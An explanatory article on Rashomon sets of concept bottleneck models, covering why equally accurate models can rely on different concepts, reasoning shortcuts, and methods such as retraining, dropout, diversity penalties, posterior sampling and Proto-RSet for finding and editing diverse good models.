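# Rashomon sets of concept bottleneck models: equally accurate models that reason from different concepts

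## What are concept bottleneck models and Rashomon sets?

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a machine-learning model that makes predictions in two stages. It first predicts human-readable properties of the input, called concepts, such as "stripes" for a photograph of an animal or "bone spur" for an x-ray. It then predicts the label from those concepts alone. A Rashomon set is the collection of all models of a given kind that perform almost as well on a dataset as a good reference model. A Rashomon set of CBMs can include many that rely on different concepts, even though all are almost equally accurate on the same images. *Many Ways to be Right* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a bird whose species can be identified from its wing pattern or the shape of its beak. Ordinary training returns a single model that relies on one of these features.

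Feng and colleagues (Duke, UNC Chapel Hill and Rutgers) developed a method for finding several such models at once. Their paper has two versions, the first from November 2025 and a revised one titled *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models*. The versions use different baselines and settings, so a number from one does not apply to the other.

### From image to concepts to label

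Models of this shape are older than their present name. Researchers used them around 2009 to recognise faces and animals, until neural networks that went straight from pixels to label overtook them in accuracy. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived the idea with a simple recipe: take an ordinary neural network, resize one of its layers so that it has exactly one unit per concept, and add a training term that pushes each unit towards its concept. Everything up to that layer is the concept encoder, g. Everything after it is the label classifier, f. The prediction for an input x is f(g(x)), and nothing about x reaches f except what passes through the concept layer. Training requires images with both concept labels and class labels, but at test time the image is enough. (The vocabulary varies. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) has "concept detectors" and a "front-end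 model" for the same two parts.)

Take a photograph of a tiger in high grass, and a toy CBM with three concepts and two possible labels, tiger and lion. For each concept the encoder produces a raw score, the concept activation or logit. A score above zero means "present", and its size expresses confidence: the logistic function turns +3 into a probability of about 95 percent and −1 into about 27 percent. The label classifier here is a single linear layer, which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the products. With invented numbers:

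| Concept | Activation | Weight for "tiger" | Weight for "lion" |
|---|---|---|---|
| orange | +2 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| stripes | −1 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| claws | +3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The grass hides most of the coat, and the encoder has missed the stripes. "Tiger" gets 2 − 1.5 + 1.5 = 2 and "lion" gets 1 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 4, so the model outputs the wrong label. A person who looks at the activations can find the mistake and change "stripes" to +3. "Tiger" then gets 8 and "lion" gets −2, without any retraining. Correcting a concept at test time is called intervention, and it is the main practical attraction of the architecture.

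The +3 comes from the method Koh and colleagues used in their bird experiments, which they considered ad hoc. They set a corrected activation to the 95th percentile of its values over the training data if the concept was present, and to the 5th percentile if it was absent. Feeding probabilities instead of raw activations into the label classifier made intervention work better, but raised the error without intervention from 19.9 to 22.4 percent.

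Their evidence that intervention helps is fairly strong, but it comes from simulation. When the model graded arthritis from 0 to 3 on knee x-rays, replacing two of the ten predicted concepts with their true values cut the typical error (root mean square) from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The true values came from the dataset, not from a radiologist working with the model. The bird experiments also assumed that the human never misidentifies a concept.

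An intervention changes a value inside the model, not in the world. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which may predict arthritis well without causing it. Correcting the predicted swelling can improve the predicted grade, but this doesn't imply that reducing the swelling would cure the arthritis.

### The loss, and two kinds of accuracy

Feng and colleagues, like most later work, train both parts together on a joint loss:

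joint loss = task loss + λ × concept loss

The task loss measures how far the predicted label is from the true label, the concept loss measures how far the predicted concepts are from the true concepts, and λ sets the weight of the concept loss relative to the task loss. As λ approaches zero, the concept labels stop affecting training, and the result is an ordinary network with a narrow middle layer. As λ grows very large, the procedure approaches sequential training, which first fits the encoder to the concepts alone and then fits the classifier to the encoder's output.

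The choice of λ can affect the model in ways that can't be seen from its label predictions. When Koh and colleagues set λ to 0.01 on the x-rays, the concept layer matched the true concepts less closely, and replacing predicted concepts with true ones made the predicted grades slightly less accurate.

A CBM is evaluated on both task accuracy and concept accuracy. Task accuracy is how often f(g(x)) matches the true label. Concept accuracy is how often g(x) matches the true concepts, averaged over all of them. The bottleneck need not reduce task accuracy much. In the 2020 experiments, the jointly trained bird model had an error of 19.9 percent, compared with 17.5 percent for an ordinary network, and on the x-rays the CBM had a slightly lower error than the ordinary network (0.418 against 0.441).

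High concept accuracy can be misleading. If most concepts are absent from most images, a model that always outputs "absent" scores well. Koh and colleagues compared their bird CBM with a linear probe, a simple classifier that tries to recover concepts from inside an ordinary network. The concept error was 3 percent for the CBM and 9 percent for the probe. The gap was larger on the F1 score, which balances missed concepts against false alarms, with 0.92 for the CBM and 0.77 for the probe. An activation is also a graded number rather than a yes or no, so it can carry information beyond the concept's true label, a problem known as concept leakage.

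### The Rashomon effect

In Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon* (1950), four witnesses give coherent but incompatible accounts of the same encounter. The statistician Leo Breiman brought the name into statistics and machine learning in 2001. According to *Can we Agree?* (2023), it refers there to near-optimal models for the same task that may base their predictions on different sets of features. The analogy is imperfect because the witnesses contradict one another about what happened, while two good models can agree on almost every output.

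Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) formalized the idea in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*. Given a class of models, a loss function, a reference model and a tolerance ε, the ε-Rashomon set consists of every model in the class whose expected loss is at most ε above that of the reference model. The reference is usually the best model in the class, according to *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019), but it need not come from machine learning. Fisher and colleagues suggest, for example, a flowchart that a hospital's emergency room already uses. They think of the set as the range of models that different analysts might reasonably have arrived at, given different choices about measurement, data cleaning or which variables to include.

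Fisher and colleagues defined it because analysts often judge a variable's importance by inspecting only one fitted model. To measure how much a model relies on a variable, they scramble the variable so that it carries no information about the outcome, then divide the loss after scrambling by the loss before. A ratio of 1 means the model did not rely on the variable, and a ratio of 2 means its loss doubled. They then find the lowest and highest ratios in the Rashomon set. If the range is wide, the importance found in any single model partly reflects which model the analyst happened to fit.

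### Testing a model for membership

For CBMs, the revised version of the paper by Feng and colleagues follows a definition from Semenova, Rudin and Parr, who in 2022 used Rashomon sets to study when simpler models can match complex ones. Write L(g, f) for the joint loss of a CBM with encoder g and classifier f, measured on a validation set, that is, on images held back from training. Then

R(ε) = { (g, f) : L(g, f) ≤ L(g_ref, f_ref) + ε }

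The validation set matters because a large network can reach a very low training loss by memorising examples. The revised version sets ε = 0.03. The first version describes the criterion more loosely, as near-optimal accuracy on a given dataset.

In an invented example with λ = 1 and losses averaged over the validation images, the reference model has a task loss of 0.15 and a concept loss of 0.06. Its joint loss is 0.21, so the threshold for membership is 0.24. A candidate with a task loss of 0.16 and a concept loss of 0.07 has a joint loss of 0.23 and belongs to the set. A second candidate has a lower task loss than either model, 0.13, but its concept loss of 0.12 raises its joint loss to 0.25, so it is excluded. There is no lower limit, so a model with a lower joint loss than the reference is always a member.

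A tolerance of 0.03 is small. The usual task loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. If a member used the whole tolerance on the task loss, its typical (geometric mean) probability for the correct label would be about 3 percent lower than the reference model's, for example 0.87 instead of 0.90.

*Variable Importance Clouds* points out that the set also depends on the loss function and the dataset, even though the notation usually hides this. For example, with λ = 4, the value that the first version used for its bird dataset, the reference model above would have a joint loss of 0.39 and the bar would be 0.42. The first candidate, with a joint loss of 0.16 + 4 × 0.07 = 0.44, would no longer qualify, even though neither model has changed. "Equally good" therefore always depends on how labels are weighed against concepts. A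 single joint loss lets a model make up for weaker concept predictions with better label predictions. Setting a separate tolerance for each measure of performance would avoid this weighing, and the more general definition in *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (Heilmann, Corbucci and Cerrato, 2026) allows it.

### Ways in which good models differ

Membership says nothing about how the members differ from one another. The literature calls such differences multiplicity, and Heilmann and colleagues distinguish several kinds.

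Predictive multiplicity occurs when equally accurate models give different outputs for the same input. Two classifiers that each misclassify 4 images in 100 can disagree on as many as 8, because their errors may fall on different images. When models disagree about a person's loan or diagnosis, the outcome depends on which model someone picked.

Explanation multiplicity concerns differences in the reasons for an output. After its correction, the tiger example has activations of +2 for "orange", +3 for "stripes" and +3 for "claws". In the toy model, stripes supplied 4.5 of the 8 points for "tiger". A second model with weights of 3, 0.5 and 0.5 would reach 9 points, with 6 from "orange". Both models could output "tiger", and comparing their accuracies would not reveal their different reasons. Feng and colleagues set out to find this kind of difference, and CBMs suit the purpose because a person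 can compare their named concepts across models.

Models can also differ in properties that the loss does not measure, and fairness is the standard example. If two groups are the same size, a face classifier that is 90 percent accurate on both has the same overall accuracy as one that is 95 percent accurate on one group and 85 percent accurate on the other.

A neural network's Rashomon set contains countless models, but most are redundant because a tiny change to the weights gives a new model that behaves the same. Feng and colleagues therefore look for a Rashomon slice, a finite sample of members trained to differ from one another.

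### The five image datasets

The first version of their paper uses four datasets, and the revised version adds medical images from HAM10000.

| Dataset | Images | Classes | Concepts | Source of the concept labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AwA2 | animals | 50 species | 85 | human annotators |
| CUB | birds | 200 species | 312 | human annotators |
| CIFAR-10 | small everyday photographs | 10 | machine-generated list | CLIP, a pretrained image-and-text model |
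| HAM10000 | skin lesions | 7 diagnoses | 139 | machine-generated |
| CelebA | faces of celebrities | 256 composite classes | 6 | facial attributes supplied with the dataset |

The meaning of concept accuracy depends on the last column. The CIFAR-10 concept labels come from CLIP, a model that scores how well a piece of text fits an image, rather than from people. Feng and colleagues took this labelling pipeline from Oikarinen and colleagues. High concept accuracy on CIFAR-10 therefore shows agreement with CLIP, which is weaker evidence than agreement with a person.

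Human labels also have problems. Koh and colleagues found the CUB annotations noisy, so they cleaned them by majority vote and kept 112 attributes. If more than half the crows in the data were labeled as having black wings, for example, every crow got that label. Feng and colleagues used the annotations as provided, which is probably much of the reason the first version of their paper reports a concept accuracy of about 90 percent on CUB, compared with 97 percent in Koh and colleagues' 2020 paper. In AwA2, some concepts are hardly visible. "Hunter" and "stalker" describe what a tiger does, so an encoder can only predict them in a still photograph from something else in the picture.

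CelebA differs from the other datasets because its classes are combinations of attributes. Feng and colleagues took eight yes-or-no facial attributes, which gives 2⁸ = 256 possible combinations, and used the first six as the concepts. Six yes-or-no concepts have only 64 patterns, so four classes share each pattern, and a classifier given only the correct yes-or-no answers would have to guess among the four. In the first version, no method exceeded 48 percent task accuracy, although concept accuracy was around 90 percent. Having only six concepts also leaves very little room for two models to use different ones.

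## Why can equally accurate concept models reason differently?

Most concept lists contain more concepts than a classifier needs. A set of k yes-or-no concepts can distinguish at most 2ᵏ classes. Five concepts give 32 combinations and six give 64, so distinguishing the 50 species in AwA2 takes at least six concepts, and the dataset supplies 85.

Six is only a lower bound, because six concepts are enough only if no two species share a pattern. We can roughly estimate the redundancy among the 85 concepts by assuming that each species has one fixed pattern, with each concept present or absent by an independent coin toss. The probability that two given species match on all 17 chosen concepts is then 1/2¹⁷. There are 1,225 pairs of species, so the expected number of matching pairs is about 0.009, and 17 randomly chosen concepts would separate all 50 species about 99 percent of the time. The 85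 concepts make five groups of 17, so five models could classify almost perfectly without sharing any concepts. Real concepts overlap (an animal with paws probably has claws too), so the true redundancy is smaller, but still large.

A linear classifier can use any such group. It can score each species by the number of concepts on which the image matches that species' pattern. If no two patterns are the same, the right species gets the highest score.

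### Two rules for a tiger

Suppose a model must decide whether an animal is a tiger using three concepts (stripes, orange, forest). The data contain tigers (1, 1, 1), deer (0, 0, 1) and goldfish (0, 1, 0). One classifier uses only stripes, with the score stripes − 0.5. Another uses orange and forest, with the score orange + forest − 1.5. A positive score means "tiger".

| Animal | Concepts | Stripes classifier | Orange-and-forest classifier |
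|---|---|---|---|
| tiger | (1, 1, 1) | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| deer | (0, 0, 1) | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| goldfish | (0, 1, 0) | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| white tiger, not in the data | (1, 0, 1) | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| fox in a forest, not in the data | (0, 1, 1) | −0.5 | +0.5 |

The two classifiers give the same scores on the data, so they have the same accuracy and the same loss. A membership test based on that loss therefore can't distinguish them. They differ outside the data, on the white tiger, which the second classifier misses, and on the fox, which it calls a tiger. The data don't contain the knowledge about animals needed to tell that the first classifier is better.

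Any mixture of these two classifiers, with a share t of the first and 1 − t of the second, also gives the same scores on the data. Its score for the white tiger is t − 0.5, so the answer flips at t = 0.5. Ordinary training ends up at one of these mixtures, and which one depends on things like the starting weights.

In the revised version of their paper, Feng and colleagues ran a test close to this toy case on real images. They took eight concepts that describe tigers, such as "orange", "stripes" and "claws", reversed the sign of five activations at a time, and measured how much accuracy each member of their slice lost on the tiger images in the test set. For the same five concepts, some members lost nothing and others lost up to 99.5 percent. This is direct evidence that the members rely on different concepts, although it covers only one class.

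Models can also use the absence of a concept as evidence, which gives them more ways to reach the same diagnosis. The revised version compares three members that all correctly diagnose dermatofibroma, a benign skin growth. One relies mainly on the lesion's shape, using concepts such as "round/oval shapes". Another relies mainly on the absence of features such as "yellow necrosis". In the third, most of the leading concepts count against the diagnosis, and only "pinkish tone" directly supports it. All three members predicted the concepts correctly here, so they differ in how they use the concepts, not in whether they recognise them.

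### CelebA has no spare concepts

CelebA is the opposite case, since predicting all six concepts correctly still leaves four possible classes. Dropping one concept would leave eight. If the facial attributes were balanced and independent, the best possible accuracy would fall from 25 to 12.5 percent.

A model that ignores one of the six concepts therefore loses accuracy, at least if its activations carry only the yes-or-no answers. Two accurate models can weigh the six differently, but they can't rely on separate groups of concepts as they could in AwA2. Concept coverage counts the distinct concepts that appear among any member's ten most important, so it can't exceed six here, whatever the training method.

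The best method reached 48 percent in the first version, above the 25 percent of the idealised calculation. That gap alone doesn't prove that the activations contained extra information, because facial attributes are correlated, and a classifier that has learned which combinations are common can exceed 25 percent by guessing.

### When do the data fix the concepts?

Without concept labels, the concepts themselves can also change meaning while every predicted label stays correct. Researchers first studied this problem in neuro-symbolic models, where a neural network predicts concepts and a fixed logical rule turns them into a label. For example, a driving model might confuse pedestrians with red lights. The car has to stop for both, so the confusion doesn't increase the training loss.

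Such a solution is called a reasoning shortcut. According to *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026), a shortcut arises when relabelling the concepts leaves the rule's output unchanged, so the correct labelling can't be identified from the data. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. For instance, if no rule connects two groups of concepts, a model can swap concepts within one group without affecting the other.

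A CBM also learns the rule that maps concepts to labels, which gives it more ways to reach the right labels. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to this case. In its running example, a model sees two handwritten digits and must predict whether their sum is odd. A model that reads every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1 always gives the right answer, even though it misreads every digit except 0 and 1. For example, it reads 7 and 4 as 1 and 0, and both pairs have an odd sum.

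To state their result, let c be the true concepts of an input, α the map from true concepts to the ones that the model predicts, and β the model's rule from predicted concepts to labels. Let β* be the correct rule. The pair (α, β) fits the data perfectly if

β(α(c)) = β*(c) for every combination c that occurs in the data.

The correct pair always fits. A pair that only renames or reorders the concepts also fits if β undoes the change, and Bortolotti and colleagues accept it as correct too. Any other pair that fits is a joint reasoning shortcut.

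The main theorem is that a task has no joint shortcuts if it has no deterministic ones, meaning shortcuts where α and β always give a single definite output. Every model that reaches the maximum likelihood then learns the right concepts and the right rule, up to renaming. There are finitely many deterministic pairs, so one can in principle count a task's deterministic shortcuts before training a model.

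The theorem assumes that the input determines the concepts and that the concepts determine the label. It also assumes that the classifier can't become more confident by spreading probability over two concept combinations that lead to different labels. Image datasets don't always meet these conditions. A photo of a bird from behind may not show the shape of its beak, and in CelebA the concepts don't determine the label because four classes share each concept pattern.

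A model has more possible shortcuts when it also learns the rule. For the odd-or-even task with only the lowest few digits, Bortolotti and colleagues found about 60 shortcuts when the rule is fixed and about 110,000 when the model learns it. Most of the 110,000 differ only in how the rule treats digits that the model never predicts, and without these duplicates about 130 remain. The gap grows with the number of digits.

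The experiments mostly agree with the theory. When the task was to predict the sum itself, which has no shortcuts if the model processes each digit separately, a CBM trained without any concept labels recovered the digits with an F1 score of 0.99. When the task was only to predict whether the sum is odd, the same kind of model scored 0.90 on the labels and 0.09 on the digits. But the good result on sums depended on a small extra term in the training loss. Without it, the digit score was 0.74 even though the label score was still 0.98, so a theorem about models at the exact optimum doesn't guarantee that training will find the right concepts.

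### What do concept labels settle?

Feng and colleagues do train their CBMs with concept labels, which rules out a large part of the problem. Under the assumptions above, if every concept has labels, α must leave the concepts unchanged, so a model can't label pedestrians as red lights when the training data label both.

Concept labels don't fix β, because they constrain the rule only on concept patterns that occur in the data. In the toy case, three of the eight possible patterns occur. The answers for the other five are open, so 2⁵ = 32 different yes-or-no rules fit perfectly. AwA2 has 37,322 images and 2⁸⁵ possible patterns (about 4 × 10²⁵), so nearly all patterns are missing. Requiring a linear classifier narrows the choice, but every mixture on the line between the two tiger classifiers is linear.

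This matters in practice when concepts are correlated. If two concepts almost always occur together, the classifier can use either, regardless of which one the correct rule depends on. Bortolotti and colleagues tested this on the odd-or-even task by removing every pair with an even digit followed by an odd one from the training data, which left even-even, odd-odd and odd-even pairs. A simple shortcut that fits these data is to replace even digits with 0 and odd digits with 1, then subtract the second from the first. This gives 1 for odd-even pairs and 0 for the rest, but it fails on every even-odd pair.

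| Supervision besides the labels | Label F1, familiar kinds of pair | Label F1, even-odd pairs |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| correct rule | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| all concepts | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| all concepts and correct rule | 0.97 | 0.97 |

"Correct rule" means that the classifier was also trained directly on true concepts paired with their labels. Concept labels alone helped, but the model still failed on most of the new pairs. The 0.40 is an average over five training runs, with a spread of 0.14 on the new pairs and 0.01 on the familiar ones. Runs that scored almost the same on familiar data therefore differed on new data, as the two tiger classifiers do.

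We can infer little about photographs of animals from the size of the drop, because this is a small synthetic task with a deliberate gap in the data. But the same mechanism applies to them. With good concept labels, equally accurate CBMs should differ mainly in their label classifiers. Their encoders can also differ somewhat, because a concept label determines which side of zero an activation should fall on but not how far from zero it should be.

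The theory also gives a reason to keep more than one model. If several readings of the concepts fit the data equally well, there is no evidence for choosing one over the others. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* argues that a predictor should then be equally uncertain between them, and lists an ensemble trained for diversity as one way to achieve this.

### Different concept lists

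All members of a Rashomon slice share one list of concepts, which the researchers choose. For the skin lesions in HAM10000, Feng and colleagues started from a pool of concepts that another group had generated with GPT-4. They ranked the candidates for each diagnosis by how well CLIP's scores separated that diagnosis from the others, kept the top 20 for each of the seven diagnoses and merged the results into 139 concepts. Keeping the top ten for each would have given at most 70. Researchers can't tell from a slice trained on one list which concepts models trained on the other would have relied on.

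No concept list is complete, either. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) built a library of over 33,000 concepts for a language model, and the model still has a separate part for information that the named concepts don't cover. An ordinary CBM has no such part, so if its list lacks something the label depends on, the model either loses accuracy or passes the information through concepts that are supposed to mean something else.

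The second possibility weakens the link between a model's accuracy and the meaning of its concepts. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Yan and colleagues (2023) that a CBM can reach similar accuracy with random words in place of its concepts.

Concepts can preserve the information a classifier needs even when their meanings have nothing to do with the task. Suppose a pretrained network describes each image by two numbers, a and b, and a concept's activation is a weighted sum of them. If the activation is a + b for "spoon" and a − b for "Tuesday", then half the sum of the two activations is a, and half the difference is b. A linear classifier on "spoon" and "Tuesday" can therefore compute anything that a linear classifier on the original numbers could. The same holds for d numbers and any list of words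 that includes d with linearly independent weights.

This trick needs many concepts, so one remedy is to limit how many a prediction may use. In 2024, Srivastava and colleagues proposed a way to measure how many it uses, which De Santis and colleagues generalised as the number of contributing concepts. This measure also shows whether an explanation is readable, because naming the few most important concepts doesn't explain a prediction if all the others together contribute much more.

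The choice of concepts matters much more under such a limit. De Santis and colleagues report that existing CBMs then often perform much worse than ordinary networks. They propose taking the concepts from a trained network instead of choosing them in advance. To find candidate concepts, they use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the first one's internal activity into parts, only a few of which are active at a time. GPT-4.1 names each candidate after comparing ten images that activate it strongly with ten that don't. A multimodal language model then labels up to about 1,000 images per concept for training the CBM.

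They found that these CBMs were consistently more accurate across several datasets than earlier ones that used equally many concepts per prediction. The methods also differ in how they label images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the concept list. Still, it suggests that concept lists are interchangeable mainly when a model can use a great many concepts at once.

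## What ways are there of obtaining many good models that differ?

The simplest way is to train the same CBM several times with different random seeds. The seed sets the starting weights and usually the order of the training images. In the tiger example, a new seed can therefore lead to a different mixture of the two rules.

A new seed can also produce a worse model, so each candidate still has to pass the membership test. The revised version of the paper by Feng and colleagues bases this test on counts of wrong labels and wrong concepts instead of cross-entropy. With λ = 1, its tolerance of 0.03 allows, for example, label and concept error rates that are each 1.5 percentage points higher than the reference model's. The reference model is the retrained model with the lowest validation loss across seeds.

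### Retraining and dropout

Nothing in retraining encourages the models to differ. Feng and colleagues also start every run from the same pretrained backbone, the large network that makes up most of the encoder. Only the small layers that output concepts and labels start from different weights, which probably makes the models more alike than if all the weights started at random.

Retraining with different seeds is slow, but it needs less memory than their comparison suggests. Ten models trained at once on AwA2 took 37.09 GiB of GPU memory, with 217 million trainable parameters between them. Models that differ only in their seeds don't depend on each other, so they can be trained one after another in roughly a tenth of the memory. In the revised version, this baseline needed 34 passes through the AwA2 training data at 843 seconds each, or about eight hours, and each additional model requires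 another full training run.

Dropout avoids the repeated training. It switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step, so that the network can't depend too heavily on any one of them. Engineers normally turn dropout off after training, but in 2024 Hsu and colleagues left it on to explore Rashomon sets, because each random pattern of switched-off units, called a mask, defines a slightly different model. Feng and colleagues adapted this to CBMs by putting dropout layers throughout the backbone, training one CBM, and then fixing a different mask for each member.

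Producing each dropout member requires only one pass through the network, and storing it requires only its random seed, but the members are all copies of one model with some units removed. If dropout removes few units, the copies behave nearly alike, and if it removes many, they make too many mistakes to qualify. Feng and colleagues seem to have met both problems. In the revised version of their paper, the top-ten lists of the dropout members on AwA2 contained only 19 distinct concepts, compared with 43 for retraining, and no dropout member qualified on CUB or HAM10000.

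### One encoder or several

Another option is to train one concept encoder with several label classifiers attached to it. The encoder and classifiers train together, with a penalty when the classifiers' label predictions are too similar. The first version of the paper calls this c2y, for the step from concepts (c) to the label (y). The revised version calls it DivEnsemble and adapts it from Zhang and colleagues' 2020 method for diverse ensembles.

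Since all members share the encoder, they also share its mistakes. If the encoder fails to detect the stripes on a tiger in high grass, every classifier receives the same wrong activation for stripes, though a classifier that gives stripes little weight may still output "tiger".

A penalty on similar predictions is also badly suited to finding models that reason differently. The two tiger classifiers give the same scores on all the training data, so the penalty would not distinguish them. It can only favor classifiers whose outputs on the training images differ, for instance in confidence, and this competes with getting the labels right. In the revised version, no DivEnsemble member qualified on CUB, HAM10000 or CelebA.

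The opposite choice is to give every member its own full network and apply the diversity penalty to the concepts. The first version calls this x2c, for the step from the input (x) to the concepts. It lets members differ in how they recognise concepts as well as in how they use them. The resulting set is as large as one made by retraining, and the members can't simply be trained one after another, because the penalty compares them at every training step.

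The first version gives these costs for ten members on AwA2:

| Method | What differs between members | GPU memory | Trainable parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| retraining | all weights, by chance | 37.09 GiB | 217.0 million |
| dropout | which units are missing | 4.16 GiB | 21.7 million |
| c2y | label classifier | 4.66 GiB | 21.7 million |
| x2c | all weights, through a penalty | 37.09 GiB | 217.0 million |

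In its experiments with a smaller backbone, ResNet-18, the first version adds Partialx2c, a variant that takes less compute. All members share one frozen backbone, and each has a small trainable module between the backbone and the concept layer. Partialx2c and x2c were the most diverse baselines, and on some measures they matched or beat the Rashomon slice. The revised version omits both, so it doesn't show how the final slice compares with the strongest baselines.

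### Drawing many models and keeping a few

One can train many good models first and then choose a varied selection, rather than making diversity part of training. Brown, Havasi and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Diverse Concept Proposals for Concept Bottleneck Models*, did this for data without concept labels, where a model may learn concepts that predict well but mean nothing to a person. Their method gives an expert several sets of concepts to choose from.

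The first step uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to sample settings of the model's weights in proportion to their Bayesian posterior probability, which combines a prior belief about the weights with how well the model fits the labels. The method treats the current weights as a ball on a landscape where more probable settings lie lower. It gives the ball a random push, follows its path for a few steps, and then accepts or rejects the end point. Brown and colleagues restarted the process ten times so that the samples would not all come from one valley.

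They then discard every draw below a chosen accuracy, which serves the same purpose as the membership test for a Rashomon set. Most of the remaining draws resemble each other, so they compare two ways of choosing a few:

- Greedy search starts with a random proposal. In each round, it measures how far every candidate is from the nearest proposal already chosen, and adds the candidate for which this distance is largest.
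- K-means sorts the candidates into as many clusters as there are places, and keeps the candidate closest to the centre of each cluster.

Brown and colleagues tested this on an artificial dataset with a known answer. It has six clusters of 200 points, arranged in a hexagon, with two possible labels. A concept here is a straight line that separates some clusters from the others. Each line passes through two of the six gaps between neighbouring clusters, so there are 15 possible concepts, one for each pair of gaps. Classifying the data takes at least three concepts, and they count seven combinations that work.

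With 20 proposals, greedy search found six of the seven working combinations, using either Euclidean distance or the share of points on which two proposals disagree. K-means found only one. Brown and colleagues suspect that the centre of a cluster often lies between two true concepts and matches neither. K-means did slightly better at finding individual concepts, with 11 of the 15 against greedy search's 9.

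Greedy search with cosine similarity also found only one combination. The paper concludes that the choice of distance measure makes little difference, which is hard to reconcile with a gap between one combination and six. The printed formula may explain the gap. It has greedy search pick the candidate with the highest value of the measure, which for cosine similarity would be a near copy of a proposal already chosen. But the text refers to cosine distance, so the code may have correctly picked dissimilar candidates.

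The method works without concept labels, which makes it harder to find six combinations. Three concepts can appear in 6 orders, and each can be replaced by its opposite, so one explanation has 6 × 2³ = 48 versions. The distance measures compare concepts position by position, so they would count many of these versions as very different models. CBMs trained with concept labels don't have this problem because the labels determine what each position means.

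The second test used hospital records from the MIMIC-III database, with 2,252 measurements of five vital signs. Brown and colleagues defined a concept for each sign, such as a heart rate beyond a clinical threshold, and labeled a case urgent if at least two signs were beyond their thresholds. The method was not given these concepts, and it recovered four of the five, missing blood pressure. The paper also reports that the full explanation appeared within the first three proposals, but doesn't explain how that is possible if none of 20 proposals contained blood pressure.

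An expert can also accept one concept and ask for others that complete it. In the hexagon, every variant of the method found both valid completions. On the hospital data, after Brown and colleagues fixed the concept for respiratory rate, the method found only one or two of the remaining four. This is a weak result for the part of the method that a doctor would probably use most.

The models in these tests are tiny. Both parts of each model are logistic regressions, so a CBM with two inputs, three concepts and one label has 13 weights, while one of the AwA2 models has about 21.7 million. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo needs gradients for every step of every draw, and in a space that large, a limited number of draws may cover only a small part of the good models.

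Choosing a small and varied subset is useful whatever method produces the candidate models. In *Practical and Efficient Rashomon Set Sampling for Model Interpretability*, Li, Barnard and Deng require any sampler of Rashomon sets to choose such a subset and to accept any reference model and any loss function.

### Calculating the good last layers

Nearly all the good solutions for one part of a network can be described at once. This has worked for prototype networks (ProtoPNets), which classify an image by comparing parts of it with learned prototypes. A prototype corresponds to a patch from a training image, such as the wing of a particular bird. As in a typical CBM, a last linear layer turns a list of readable scores into a label, but the scores have no names because training selects the prototypes.

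Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, fix the backbone and the prototypes and vary only the last layer. Their method is called Proto-RSet. With everything else fixed, training the last layer is ordinary logistic regression, which has a single best solution w*. Near w*, the loss of other weights w is approximately

ℓ(w) ≈ ℓ(w*) + ½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*)

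The matrix H, called the Hessian, describes how sharply the loss curves upwards in each direction. There is no term for the slope because the slope is zero at the lowest point. If θ is the highest acceptable loss, the good last layers are those with

(w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*) ≤ 2(θ − ℓ(w*))

These weights form an ellipsoid around w*. It is long in directions where the loss hardly rises and short where it rises quickly.

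Suppose the best loss is 0.20 and θ is 10 percent higher, at 0.22, so that the right-hand side is 0.04. Suppose also that two prototypes, each with a weight of 1, tend to respond to the same images, and that H has 1 on its diagonal and 0.99 elsewhere. Both weights can rise together only to about 1.1. But one weight can fall by as much as 1.4 if the other rises by the same amount, because the two prototypes supply almost the same evidence. For example, setting the first weight to 0 and the second to 1.99 makes the left-hand side about 0.02, half the limit.

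Donnelly and colleagues show a real case of this. When they removed prototype 414 from a network, the weight of prototype 415 roughly doubled, although the two prototypes looked fairly different. This is the same kind of trade as in the tiger example, but here a formula gives the whole range of possible trades.

The ellipsoid also makes editing fast. Removing a prototype means keeping only the weights for which its coefficient is zero, which is the intersection of the ellipsoid with a plane. This intersection is also an ellipsoid, so a user can then remove another prototype in the same way. If the plane misses the ellipsoid, the network can't stay within the loss limit without that prototype, and the program can report this to the user. Requiring a prototype to have at least a certain weight is harder to handle because the remaining shape is no longer an ellipsoid, so Donnelly and colleagues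 apply such requirements last.

The main technical obstacle is the size of H. With 200 classes and ten prototypes for each, a full last layer has 2,000 × 200 = 400,000 weights, and H has 160 billion entries. At four bytes per entry, this is 640 gigabytes. Donnelly and colleagues avoid it by letting each prototype count only towards its own class. That leaves 2,000 weights and a matrix of 16 megabytes. (The paper gives 5.12 terabytes and 128 megabytes, which are the right numbers for bits instead of bytes.)

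They tested the method on birds, cars and dogs, with six backbones for each dataset. Calculating the set took less than 20 minutes in all 18 cases, after 72 GPU hours spent finding a good reference network. They then removed up to 100 random prototypes, one at a time. Each removal took at most a few seconds, and test accuracy stayed about the same.

In a user study, they trained a bird classifier on images with a deliberate flaw. Each of the first 100 species had a square of its own colour pasted into its training images, and some prototypes learned to look for the squares. The researchers recruited people online to find and remove these prototypes, and used the results of the 31 who did the task acceptably. The participants removed 81 prototypes on average, although the researchers had judged only 27 to be clearly flawed. The same removals with four methods gave:

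| Method | Computing time | Change in validation accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Proto-RSet | 2.1 minutes | −0.5 |
| set the weights to zero | almost none | −6.4 |
| set the weights to zero and retrain the last layer | 8.4 minutes | −0.6 |
| ProtoPDebug, an earlier editing method | 93.7 minutes | +0.8 |

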